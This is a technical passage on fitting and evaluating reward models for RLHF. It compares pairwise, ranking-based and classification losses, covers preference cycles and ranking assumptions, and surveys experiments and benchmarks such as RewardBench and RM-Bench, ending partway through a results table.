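The simplest way to handle ties is to drop them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* excluded the 22% of its samples whose averaged preference rounded to zero. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side, a soft label with q = 0.5 that pulls the two scores together. The formula in the table, from an extension Roger Davidson published in 1970, treats a tie as a third possible outcome. With ν = 1, two replies with equal scores each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. At a score gap of 2, the better reply wins 67% of comparisons, loses 9% and ties the rest.

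Regression doesn't require pairs. Annotators rate each reply on a fixed scale, so a score is meaningful without comparison to other scores, and a developer can, for example, discard every reply that scores below 2 out of 4. The weakness is that people rate inconsistently.

### Bradley-Terry against regression

Comparing these losses fairly is difficult because rating datasets and preference datasets usually contain different prompts. Wang, Bukharin and their NVIDIA colleagues avoided this problem by having annotators rate two replies separately and then choose between them, with three strengths of preference in each direction. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training. The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. But when two replies had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the choices contained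 information that the ratings did not.

The researchers fitted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to each kind of label and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply.

| Training objective | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margins | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
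| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of each preference. The difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to rank the two approaches on a benchmark of this size. The 1.2-point gap between the scaled and standard losses is stronger evidence, though it comes from one dataset and one base model. Models with equal averages can also differ by category. The margin model scored higher than the standard model on safety (94.6 versus 90.5) but lower on reasoning (94.8 versus 97.9).

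Starting from the regression model also raised the scores of the models trained with the standard loss (to 92.7) and the margin loss (to 93.0), but only the scaled loss improved on regression alone. The final version, whose weights were extrapolated beyond those of the trained model, reached 94.1. Models that wrote out a justification before choosing a reply scored 88.4 or below, and a version trained only to name the better reply reached 90.0.

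### Bradley-Terry against classification

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs to predict preference probabilities. If developers only want to pick the best of several replies, the model's scores only need to put them in the right order. They call this property order consistency and propose a simpler objective that achieves it. They label chosen replies as positive examples and rejected replies as negative ones, then train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's output before conversion to a probability serves as the reward.

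The classifier learns how likely a reply is to be preferred to a typical alternative, with a score of zero meaning an even chance. These scores can mislead when compared across prompts. An excellent reply to an easy prompt may lose half its comparisons because the alternatives are excellent too, while a mediocre reply to a hard prompt wins most of its comparisons. The scores can still rank replies to the same prompt correctly.

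The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs with six base models and two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. The reward models were small networks or decision trees using fixed numerical representations of the text, rather than full language models. An existing "golden" reward model supplied the labels, with random errors that were more likely when the scores of the two replies were closer. In the evaluation, each trained reward model picked its highest-scoring reply out of 500, and the golden model scored that reply.

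Classification generally gave better results, and its performance fell less as the labels got noisier. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Human annotators often disagree on 30% of pairs or more, which would seem to favour classification in practice. However, the simulated errors followed the same logistic curve that the Bradley-Terry loss assumes, so a wrong noise model can't explain why Bradley-Terry did worse. Small networks and limited data may be a better explanation. Best-of-500 selection also uses only the order of the scores, so the test could not detect distorted gaps between them, which do affect reinforcement learning.

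The same study examined comparisons between replies to different prompts. For example, a judge might decide whether a reply about hotels answers its request better than a reply about trains answers another. On average, two replies to different prompts differ more in quality than two replies to the same prompt, so labels should contain fewer errors. Sun and colleagues prove this under certain assumptions about how quality varies, and their cross-prompt pairs produced better reward models. The benefit was largest when replies to the same prompt were similar. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked replies out of ten, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt training still worked. When they paired the best and worst of the ten, cross-prompt training offered little improvement. Randomly chosen pairs were about as close in quality as the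 middle-ranked ones, so the problem with same-prompt training is probably common.

It is much less clear that people could supply these cross-prompt labels. A golden reward model can label any pair by subtracting the two scores, but a person would have to compare, for example, a hotel recommendation with a train timetable. Also, if the golden model learned from same-prompt comparisons, its scores have no well-founded common zero across prompts, so the labels partly reproduce its arbitrary constant for each prompt.

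### When one score does not fit

Sun and colleagues give conditions under which the Bradley-Terry formula is exact. They assume that every reply has one true score, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each score and picks the reply with the higher total. They also assume that the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. A normal distribution would give Thurstone's model instead. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives the formula as a special case of a broader probabilistic model of rewards.

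The model makes a strong assumption that noise is the same for every pair. Suppose two pairs both have a true reward gap of 1. In one, the replies are identical except that the second leaves out the parking. In the other, two long answers differ in tone, content and layout. Judges will probably agree more often on the first pair, but the formula predicts that they will choose the higher-reward reply 73% of the time in both. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and differing values among the other influences on labels, and argues that the model is useful because it gives a simple loss, not because it captures all of them.

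Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model can represent preferences exactly if the good and bad replies to a prompt come from two independent sources. Developers can sometimes check this condition from how they made the data. When it holds, the score of a reply is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the good replies to its frequency among the bad ones. Writing the good reply by editing the bad one breaks the independence, and the model may then be wrong for that dataset.

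When the model's assumptions are false, training still settles on the scores whose predicted probabilities have the lowest average KL divergence from the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the model's assumptions held and by 6.6 points when they didn't. More data reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to false assumptions.

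Suppose preferences form a cycle in which 80% of people prefer reply A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. If the dataset contains equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If it instead contains three times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.36 for A, 0 for C and −0.36 for B. The reward model then ranks A above C and C above B, although 80% of people chose the opposite in both cases. People's preferences are the same in both datasets, so the scores differ only because of how often each pair was compared.

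Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every user is consistent. Suppose one third of users rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Even when preferences contain no cycle, a single score can't distinguish users who disagree with each other from users who are each undecided. If 60% of users want the agent to book straight away and 40% want to see options first, the fitted difference in reward is 0.41. It would be the same if every user chose immediate booking 60% of the time.

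No number of anonymous pairwise labels is enough to distinguish these two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three replies. For instance, if half the users rank three replies A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. In the full rankings, however, B would never come first. Recording which annotator made each choice would also help, since several linked comparisons reveal more about a person than one.

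### Replacing the single score

One response to cycles is to give each reply a list of numbers instead of one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent reply i by a vector v<sub>i</sub> and replace the score gap with

s(i, j) = (R v<sub>i</sub>) · v<sub>j</sub>,

where R rotates each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees. Swapping the replies reverses the sign of s, and σ(s) is again the probability that i wins. In two dimensions, three replies spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 each beat the next with a probability of 70%, which no single score can reproduce. If one coordinate is the same for all replies, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. A network that reads both replies together could also represent cycles, but it would need a separate run for every pair, whereas here one run per reply is enough.

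To test this general preference model, the researchers built cycles from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, using different qualities to decide different comparisons. The general model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50.0% and 62.9% right. Bradley-Terry models give each reply a single score, which can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. The experiment shows that the general model can represent cycles, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences between replies form them.

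The results on ordinary data depend on the size of the language model. On RewardBench, the best general model improved on Bradley-Terry by 7.4 points at 2 billion parameters (82.3 against 74.9) but by only 1.3 points at 8 billion (91.9 against 90.6). RewardBench wasn't designed to contain cycles, so the gains may come from the extra flexibility of the scoring layer. Zhang and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies with an existing self-play method. The policies trained with the general model had a higher final win rate but wrote longer replies, and after a correction for length, those trained with Bradley-Terry were ahead at both model sizes.

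Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found an even smaller difference on the harder RewardBench 2. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Bradley-Terry scored 70.10 and the best general model 70.08. They also prove that a general model of fixed size can't always represent a reply that beats every member of a cycle. Their hybrid, which scored 70.95, adds an ordinary score to the vectors so that a very good reply can win regardless of any cycle among the others. They emphasise the hybrid's advantage on prompts with several equally correct answers, but the reported scores of 74.51% and 73.53% are consistent with a test of 102 items, where they would differ by one item.

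Judging by these benchmarks, a single score therefore seems good enough for most current uses with a capable language model. There is a stronger reason to use a richer model when groups of users want different things. But a general preference model fitted to pooled labels doesn't solve that problem either, because it can represent the cycle produced by the three groups of users above but not which users belong to which group.

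## Fitting a reward model to whole rankings

A labeller who ranks four replies provides more information than one who picks between two, but the loss determines how much of that information the reward model uses. The four common ways to train on a list use different parts of the ranking and can move the same scores in opposite directions.

### Four losses on one ranking

Suppose a labeller ranks three replies to the hotel request A, B, C, and the reward model currently scores them 2, 1 and 0, which already matches the labeller's order. The table gives each loss and its push on each score, which is the negative of the loss's slope with respect to that score. A positive push raises the score. The loss values can't be compared with one another because each measures a different quantity.

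| Loss | Value | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 0.408 | +0.335 | −0.245 | −0.090 |
| Pair-splitting | 0.753 | +0.388 | 0 | −0.388 |
| ListMLE | 0.721 | +0.335 | +0.024 | −0.359 |
| ListNet, with target shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 1.108 | −0.165 | +0.055 | +0.110 |

Ziegler and colleagues, whose labellers picked the best of four replies, used the best-of-K loss. It relies on the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The predicted chance that reply b is the best is

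P(b is best) = e<sup>r<sub>b</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>i</sub> e<sup>r<sub>i</sub></sup>,

where the sum covers all K replies, and the loss is the negative logarithm of this chance. In the example, A's share is e<sup>2</sup>/(e<sup>2</sup> + e + 1), or 0.665, which gives a loss of 0.408. The order of the losing replies plays no part. Training pushes B down nearly three times as hard as C, even though the labeller preferred B to C, because B has the higher score and is the stronger rival to A. That is reasonable when the label names only a winner, but it wastes information when the full order is known.

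Pair-splitting breaks the ranking into A over B, B over C and A over C, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each. The losses are 0.313, 0.313 and 0.127. The net gradient on B's score is zero because B wins one pair and loses another by the same margin.

InstructGPT is the best-known example of splitting rankings into pairs. OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. OpenAI reported in its 2022 paper on the model that shuffling all these pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit within a single pass. When a prompt has nine replies, each reply appears in eight pairs, so the network can update on the same reply eight times in one pass if those pairs are scattered across the dataset. Reward models tend to overfit when they see the same data repeatedly.

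The researchers instead kept all the pairs from a prompt together as one item in a training batch, so that they contributed to a single update. This also saved computation, because the network could score each reply once and reuse the result. For nine replies, that takes nine runs of the network, while scoring both members of all 36 pairs takes 72. The researchers also averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs, so a prompt with nine replies didn't count six times as much as one with four.

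ListMLE, the maximum-likelihood loss for the Plackett-Luce model, keeps the ranking whole. For replies numbered from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

P(1, 2, …, K) = ∏<sub>k=1</sub><sup>K</sup> e<sup>r<sub>k</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j=k</sub><sup>K</sup> e<sup>r<sub>j</sub></sup>.

Each factor is a best-of-K choice among the replies that remain. In the example, A wins the first choice with probability 0.665 and B beats C in the second with probability 0.731, so the whole ranking has probability 0.486 and the loss is 0.721. The last factor is always 1, since only one reply is left.

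ListNet needs a number for each reply as well as an order. In its usual form, it converts those numbers into target shares q<sub>i</sub>, converts the model's scores into shares p<sub>i</sub> with a softmax, and minimises −Σ<sub>i</sub> q<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>. For targets of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the scores 2, 1 and 0 give a loss of 1.108. The lowest possible loss is 1.030, which the model reaches when A scores 0.51 more than B and B scores 0.41 more than C. The current gaps of 1 are too wide, so ListNet lowers A's score and raises C's, while ListMLE and pair-splitting do the opposite.

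If a ranking appears only once, the ListMLE and pair-splitting losses keep falling as the gaps between scores widen, while ListNet's loss is lowest when the gaps match those in its targets. With two replies, ListNet is the soft-label loss from the previous section. To use ListNet, someone has to supply credible numbers for the replies and choose how to turn them into shares. An automatic metric can supply the numbers, as in *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (2023), which adapts both ListNet and ListMLE to booking dialogues. If a labeller has only put five replies in order, the ordering doesn't show whether the best deserves half the total or nine tenths.

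### Turning scores into probabilities

All four losses require a rule that turns scores into positive strengths, usually the exponential. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026) writes the same relation in reverse, defining an item's utility as the logarithm of its strength. With the exponential, as with pairs, adding a constant to every score has no effect on the loss, because it multiplies every strength by the same factor, which cancels in every fraction.

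A power function r<sup>a</sup> is an alternative. The scores then have to be positive, and multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change the shares. With a = 1, scores of 4, 2 and 1 give shares of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and so do scores of 40, 20 and 10. Adding 10 to each of the first three scores makes the shares much more even, at 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30. A larger power makes the shares less even, so with a = 2 the scores 4, 2 and 1 give 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05.

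The two rules can describe exactly the same rankings but give the policy different rewards. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) use the power function with a = 1, which they call a linear score function, and note that it amplifies differences between rewards, especially high ones. Suppose that under the exponential rule one style of reply always scores 2, while another scores 3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The steady style has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. To predict the same rankings, the linear rule needs scores of 7.4, 20.1 and 1, which give the risky style the higher average, 10.5 against 7.4. A policy trained to raise the average reward would therefore favor the steady style under the exponential rule and the risky style under the linear rule, even though both reward models fit the labels equally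 well.

When the score of a dialogue is the sum of its turn rewards, the choice between the exponential and linear rules also affects what the reward model can represent. Each turn multiplies the dialogue's strength by some factor under the exponential rule, but adds to it under the linear rule. In general, relabelling the turn rewards can't make the two models equivalent.

### Rankings don't give an absolute scale

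The standard Plackett-Luce loss doesn't give the reward model an absolute scale, however long the ranking. Every factor in the formula depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same loss, 0.721, as scores of −98, −99 and −100. Even a perfect ranking of five replies therefore gives the reward model no information about whether they are all terrible or all excellent.

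Both pairwise comparisons and longer rankings constrain how far apart the scores are. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) have to require the reward model's weights to sum to zero to make its parameters identifiable in both cases. Ziegler and colleagues instead fixed the scale by convention, normalising the reward so that the original model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

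ListNet can even discard an absolute scale that the data contained. If developers build its targets by applying a softmax to ratings, three replies rated 5, 4 and 3 get the same target shares as three rated 3, 2 and 1. Comparing replies across prompts would link the scores for different prompts, but the data still wouldn't determine one constant added to every score. To learn what score makes a reply acceptable, developers need to fit the ratings directly or use a fixed reference reply whose quality they already know.

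### How much precision pair-splitting loses

Pair-splitting treats the pairs from one ranking as independent, although they aren't. Zhu and colleagues show that it still finds the right answer, at least when their assumptions hold.

They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d features of the prompt and reply. The features are known and fixed, as if developers froze a language model and trained only the final scoring layer. They also assume that labellers' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights estimated from n rankings is at most

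C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant. The error counts only in directions where the compared replies differed, so a feature on which they never differed can have any weight. Four times as many rankings halve the bound.

If rankings of any length follow the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that one reply ranks above another is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability for that pair. A reward model fitted to the separate pairs therefore still approaches the right scores with more data. Treating dependent pairs as independent affects only the precision of the estimate.

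Full maximum likelihood, which is ListMLE applied to this linear model, also converges. With enough data, its estimates vary less from sample to sample than those from pair-splitting. For finite samples, its proven bound is worse, with an extra K<sup>4</sup> inside the square root, but Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose proof. These results concern the estimated reward, and they also show that a policy that simply maximises that estimate can still fail.

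To measure the difference in a simple case, suppose all K replies are equally good and each has its own score to estimate. The variance formulas then give the number of independent pairwise comparisons needed to estimate the scores as precisely as one ranking does.

| Replies ranked | Pairs implied | Worth under ListMLE | Worth under pair-splitting | Worth of the best choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
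| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.43 | 5.00 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 | 1.78 |

A ranking of nine replies therefore holds about as much information as 12 independent comparisons, rather than 36. Splitting it into pairs loses about an eighth of that information, and splitting a ranking of four loses 6%. Keeping only the winner loses far more. These figures will change when replies differ in quality, but they suggest that collecting the full order matters more than choosing between ListMLE and pair-splitting.

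Simulations by Zhu and colleagues show the same pattern. They drew three-dimensional features and true weights at random, used between 10 and 500 rankings, and fitted both estimators with K = 4 and K = 9. Both estimators' errors shrank as the number of rankings grew. The full-likelihood estimator had the smaller error, and the gap was larger at K = 9. Both estimators used rankings of the same length, so the labelling effort was equal.

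Results for three features may not carry over to a dialogue agent. InstructGPT's developers trained the network that produces the features as well as the final layer, and a network with billions of parameters may never have enough data for the large-sample ordering of the variances to hold. People also struggle to compare many items at once, so Zhu and colleagues keep K small and cite advice to ask about no more than seven, a limit that InstructGPT's longest lists exceeded.

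### When rankings don't follow the model

The Plackett-Luce model inherits Luce's assumption that the odds of choosing A over B don't depend on which other replies are available, usually called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Near-duplicate replies easily violate it. Suppose half of all users want the hotel agent to book straight away (reply A), while the other half want to see three options first (reply B). A third reply, A′, is a slight rewording of A. All users rank A and A′ next to each other in random order, but the first group puts both above B and the second puts both below it.

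Before A′ was added, A and B were each the favourite of half the users. B is still the favourite of half, but A and A′ now get a quarter each. The odds of A against B have gone from 1:1 to 1:2, although nobody's opinion of either has changed.

Given enough of these rankings, three of the losses settle on three different answers:

- Pair-splitting gives all three replies the same score, because every pair splits evenly.
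- The best-of-three loss puts B ahead of A by 0.69 and predicts that 67% of users prefer B.
- ListMLE puts A ahead of B by 0.25 and predicts that 56% prefer A.

ListMLE gives this result because its two stages have opposite effects on B's score. B ranks first more than a third of the time, which raises its score. But whenever A or A′ ranks first, the other copy ranks second, ahead of B, and this lowers B's score by more.

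Only pair-splitting reproduces the even division between A and B. It does so because a single score can fit these pairwise votes exactly, which isn't true of every population. The example matters for language models because replies sampled from one model to the same prompt are often near-duplicates. The extra precision of full likelihood depends on the ranking model being right.

The losses also respond differently to mistakes. Suppose five replies have scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a labeller who overlooks the missing parking puts the worst one first. Under ListMLE, that reply gets an upward push of 0.99 in the first choice and then drops out of the calculation. If the labeller instead puts the best reply last, it is passed over in four successive choices and gets a total downward push of 3.39. Pair-splitting, summed over the pairs, gives a push of 3.55 in both cases. ListMLE therefore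 reacts less strongly to a bad reply ranked too high than to a good reply ranked too low. Whether this helps depends on which mistake labellers make more often.

### Lists against pairs outside dialogue

Experiments with robots and text generation test some of these differences. Their results are often harder to interpret than they look, because labelling a list can take more work than labelling a pair.

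*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) compared full rankings with best-of-K choices, not with separate pairs. The learned reward was a weighted sum of a few features, such as a car's speed and distance from the centre of the lane. A simulated person answered 25 queries in a driving simulator and in a spacecraft-landing game, with three or five options per query. The researchers ran each condition eight times and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones in direction.

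Rankings did significantly better than best-of-K choices in both simulators, for both list lengths. Ranking three options did as well as choosing the best of five. This is at least consistent with the table above, where a ranking of three is worth more than the best of five. However, the algorithm selected its options to be informative, and they were probably not equally good.

The experiment used equal numbers of queries, but ranking five options takes a person longer than naming the best. Counting queries still made sense for the system Palan and colleagues were building, because queries were slow to compute. In a separate study with a real robot arm, each one took about 45 seconds, and participants complained about the wait. A labeller who compares written dialogues spends the time reading rather than waiting for the next query.

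Choi and colleagues held the effort equal by building lists from pairwise comparisons. In their method, LiRE, a labeller judges whether one short stretch of a robot's behaviour is better than, worse than or equal to another. LiRE places each new stretch in a growing list by binary search, comparing it first with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Placing 100 stretches takes at most 573 comparisons and puts 4,950 pairs in order. The same number of comparisons on unrelated pairs would cover 1,146 stretches but order only 573 pairs.

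The budget therefore yields many relations among a few examples instead of one relation for each of many examples. Choi and colleagues report that LiRE beat earlier methods by significant margins on most simulated robot tasks from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, two standard collections. They built new test data because a policy can do well on some popular benchmarks even when the reward is random or constant. LiRE also uses the linear score function, so its lead over standard methods does not come from the lists alone, though the paper examines the effect of each separately.

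Choi and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on unrelated pairs can't learn how strong a preference is, because each stretch is compared with only one other. That claim is too strong for a neural network, which gives similar stretches similar scores and can combine evidence from all of them. Lists do make preference strength easier to learn. But they also make the labels depend on one another, because one wrong answer early in a binary search can put a stretch in the wrong half of the list and reverse many of the pairs derived from that list.

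Despite its name, LiRE uses a pairwise loss in its main experiments, turning the finished list back into pairs and training on those. When Choi and colleagues tried a Plackett-Luce loss on the same kind of list, the pairwise loss did better in most cases. LiRE's benefit therefore seems to come from how it collects comparisons, and its results aren't evidence that a listwise objective is better in itself.

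Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, used a Plackett-Luce loss to learn a reward for each token (a word or word fragment) that a language model generates. The policy generates K texts, a person or an automatic metric ranks them, and the loss fits the combined token rewards to that order. They argue that training on lists uses more information per step, which should help when the number of steps is limited. This argument concerns computation more than labelling. When a metric ranks the texts, a longer list takes no human time, so a gain from lists in that setting would not show that they are worth the extra work when people do the ranking.

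Each token reward in the same paper lies between 0 and 1, so adding them up favours longer texts, including longer dialogues. A 30-token reply with rewards of 0.5 totals 15, while a better 20-token reply with rewards of 0.7 totals only 14. Yang and colleagues consider averaging the rewards and multiplying by the mean length of the texts in the list, which here gives 12.5 and 17.5 and ranks the better reply first. They later reported that token-level rewards beat a single reward per reply when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, by 49.3 to 36.6 on the Arena-Hard benchmark. But that experiment did not compare labels given as lists with labels given as pairs.

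A long list can also contain very little human judgement. *HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model for a wheeled robot by ranking a whole grid of possible speeds and turns for each camera image. A Plackett-Luce loss is convenient here because it avoids listing every pair. The annotators only answered five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot could turn left, and a formula generated the ranking from their answers and a reference action. Five such answers contain at most five bits of information, however many actions are ranked.

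*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can read images, ranked three, four or five pictures of a simulated robot arm by how far the task had progressed. The researchers trained one reward model on these rankings with a Plackett-Luce loss and another with pair-splitting. Both conditions used the same list lengths, number of requests and method of choosing pictures, so the labelling effort was equal. Each run requested four rankings per round for 182 rounds, and the researchers repeated every condition with five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which the trained robot succeeded.

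| Training labels and loss | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 |
| Rankings of 3, pair-splitting | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of 4, pair-splitting | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of 5, pair-splitting | 89 | 47 | 7 |
| Single pairs, Bradley-Terry | 89 | 39 | 38 |
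| True reward | 86 | 100 | 88 |

Pair-splitting did better in six of the nine matched comparisons and averaged 54%, against 52% for Plackett-Luce. The largest difference favored Plackett-Luce, which scored 26% against 7% on pressing a button with rankings of five. Katkuri and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that keeping the ranking whole can help with longer lists. That difference had a p-value of 0.045 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.405 afterwards, so it could easily be chance. The results also varied so much between seeds that the experiment could have missed a real difference of moderate size. When the researchers cut the labels to one ranking of three per round for the drawer task, success with pair-splitting ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed.

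The single-pair condition made as many requests as the ranking conditions, but each request contained only two pictures. It produced at most 728 comparisons per run, while rankings of five implied 7,280. Yet its success rate averaged 55% across the three tasks, about the same as either method with rankings, which suggests that the extra comparisons helped little here. Perhaps the image model made more mistakes when ranking several similar pictures at once, but the reported success rates aren't enough to distinguish this from other causes.

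Katkuri and colleagues also describe a similar gap between theory and experiment in work by Lee, Yi and Oh. Longer rankings improve sample efficiency in theory under the Plackett-Luce model, but in the experiments, a method that split the same rankings into pairs got better results with less computation.

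## Testing a reward model on new tasks and wordings

Katkuri and colleagues could judge each reward model by training a simulated robot with it. Doing the same for a dialogue agent requires training a language model and asking people to judge the result, so developers usually test the reward model on its own first. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking the reward model's accuracy on held-out data, its calibration and its behaviour in later use.

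### Checks before any policy training

To measure held-out accuracy, developers keep some comparisons out of training and count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the reply people preferred. When the labels come from rankings, all the pairs from one prompt have to go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the test will include replies used in training.

Wrong test labels limit a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose random mistakes have flipped 25% of the test labels, and a reward model picks the truly better reply 90% of the time. It matches the label when both are right (0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5%) and when both are wrong (0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5%), so its measured accuracy is 70%. A perfect model would score 75%. The noise also halves the differences between models, so a model that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, five points behind the first model instead of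 ten.

A flip rate of 25% is realistic. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between annotators on Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of dialogue comparisons. This implies an error rate of about 24.5% if every annotator makes independent random mistakes at the same rate. But real mistakes are not independent. If annotators favour long replies regardless of content, a reward model that has learned the same preference can score above the ceiling without judging quality any better.

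Calibration is how closely the model's predicted probabilities match the rate at which people actually prefer each reply. A score gap of 2.2 corresponds to a predicted preference of 90%, so among pairs with that gap, people should choose the higher-scoring reply about nine times in ten. A common summary is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. A model that is right on 70% of pairs and always 70% confident has a Brier score of 0.21. With the same accuracy but 95% confidence on every pair, its score is 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% every time.

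Picking the best of several replies is harder than picking the better of two. If a model scores a good reply above each of three bad ones 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it ranks the good reply first only 73% of the time. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports results for both formats on the safety and code parts of the RMB benchmark. One version of its reward model got 79.3% of pairs right but picked the best of several replies only 65.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used as an AI judge, fell from 77.7% to 59.7%.

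The last check is whether the ranking stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter. If the user misspells "parking", or the line breaks in both replies are changed, the guesthouse reply should still rank first.

### How the main benchmarks are built

Benchmarks let developers run such checks on shared data. The table compares the main ones and splits Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) into its two parts. The last column gives the score a model would get by guessing.

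| Benchmark | Test material | What makes a reply better | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts, two replies each | Existing labels, deliberate errors, checks by hand | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly one good reply and three bad | Correctness, with a separate method for each domain | 25% on most domains |
| RM-Bench | About 1,300 prompts, each with a right and a wrong reply in three styles | Correctness or safety | 50% |
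| PPE, human preference | 16,038 votes on replies from 20 models | The user's vote | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts, 32 replies each | An automatic check | 50% on pairs |

*RewardBench* (2024) covers chat, reasoning and safety. Much of its material comes from earlier test sets, and this reuse can leave accidental clues to the correct reply. In its maths section, for example, every correct reply puts the answer in a LaTeX box, while every wrong reply puts it under the heading "Answer". A reward model can therefore pick the correct reply in each maths pair from the formatting alone.

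Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots, and checked that no prompt overlapped with twenty common tests of language models. Verifier programs check whether replies follow instructions. A reply counts as factually accurate only if two AI judges agree that it is, so errors that both judges share can remain in the labels.

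A new domain called Ties covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To pass, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.0 for brown would pass, since the gap of 1.6 between green and brown is larger than the spread of 0.4 between red and green. Ties is one of the few benchmark tests in which the size of a score gap matters as well as its direction.

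*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is designed to separate substance from style. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the wrong reply, so a reward model can't succeed just by favouring the stronger writer. Each reply has a short version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine results per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers the three comparisons where the styles match, "easy" covers those where the correct reply has the more elaborate style, and "hard" covers those where the wrong reply does.

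*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE. Its human votes come from Chatbot Arena and compare models already trained on preferences, which the researchers expected to be harder to tell apart. The correctness part uses questions in general knowledge, maths, science, programming and instruction following. Four language models answered each set of questions 32 times, and the researchers dropped prompts where nearly all the answers were right or nearly all were wrong. PPE also includes a Brier score, but it is for the ranking of the 20 language models, so it doesn't show whether a reward model's predictions for individual pairs are calibrated.

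### Scores on the harder tests

By early 2025, the best reward models scored 95% or more on RewardBench. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the benchmark as nearly saturated and notes that it favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. When Malik and colleagues tested leading models on RewardBench 2, the models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

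Part of this drop comes from the format. A model that wins 95% of separate comparisons would pick the good reply out of four about 86% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The rest would have to come from harder questions or less help from accidental clues.

Malik and colleagues report these results by domain. The first two models output a score directly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is an AI judge.

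| Domain | Prompts | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | INF-ORM (70B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
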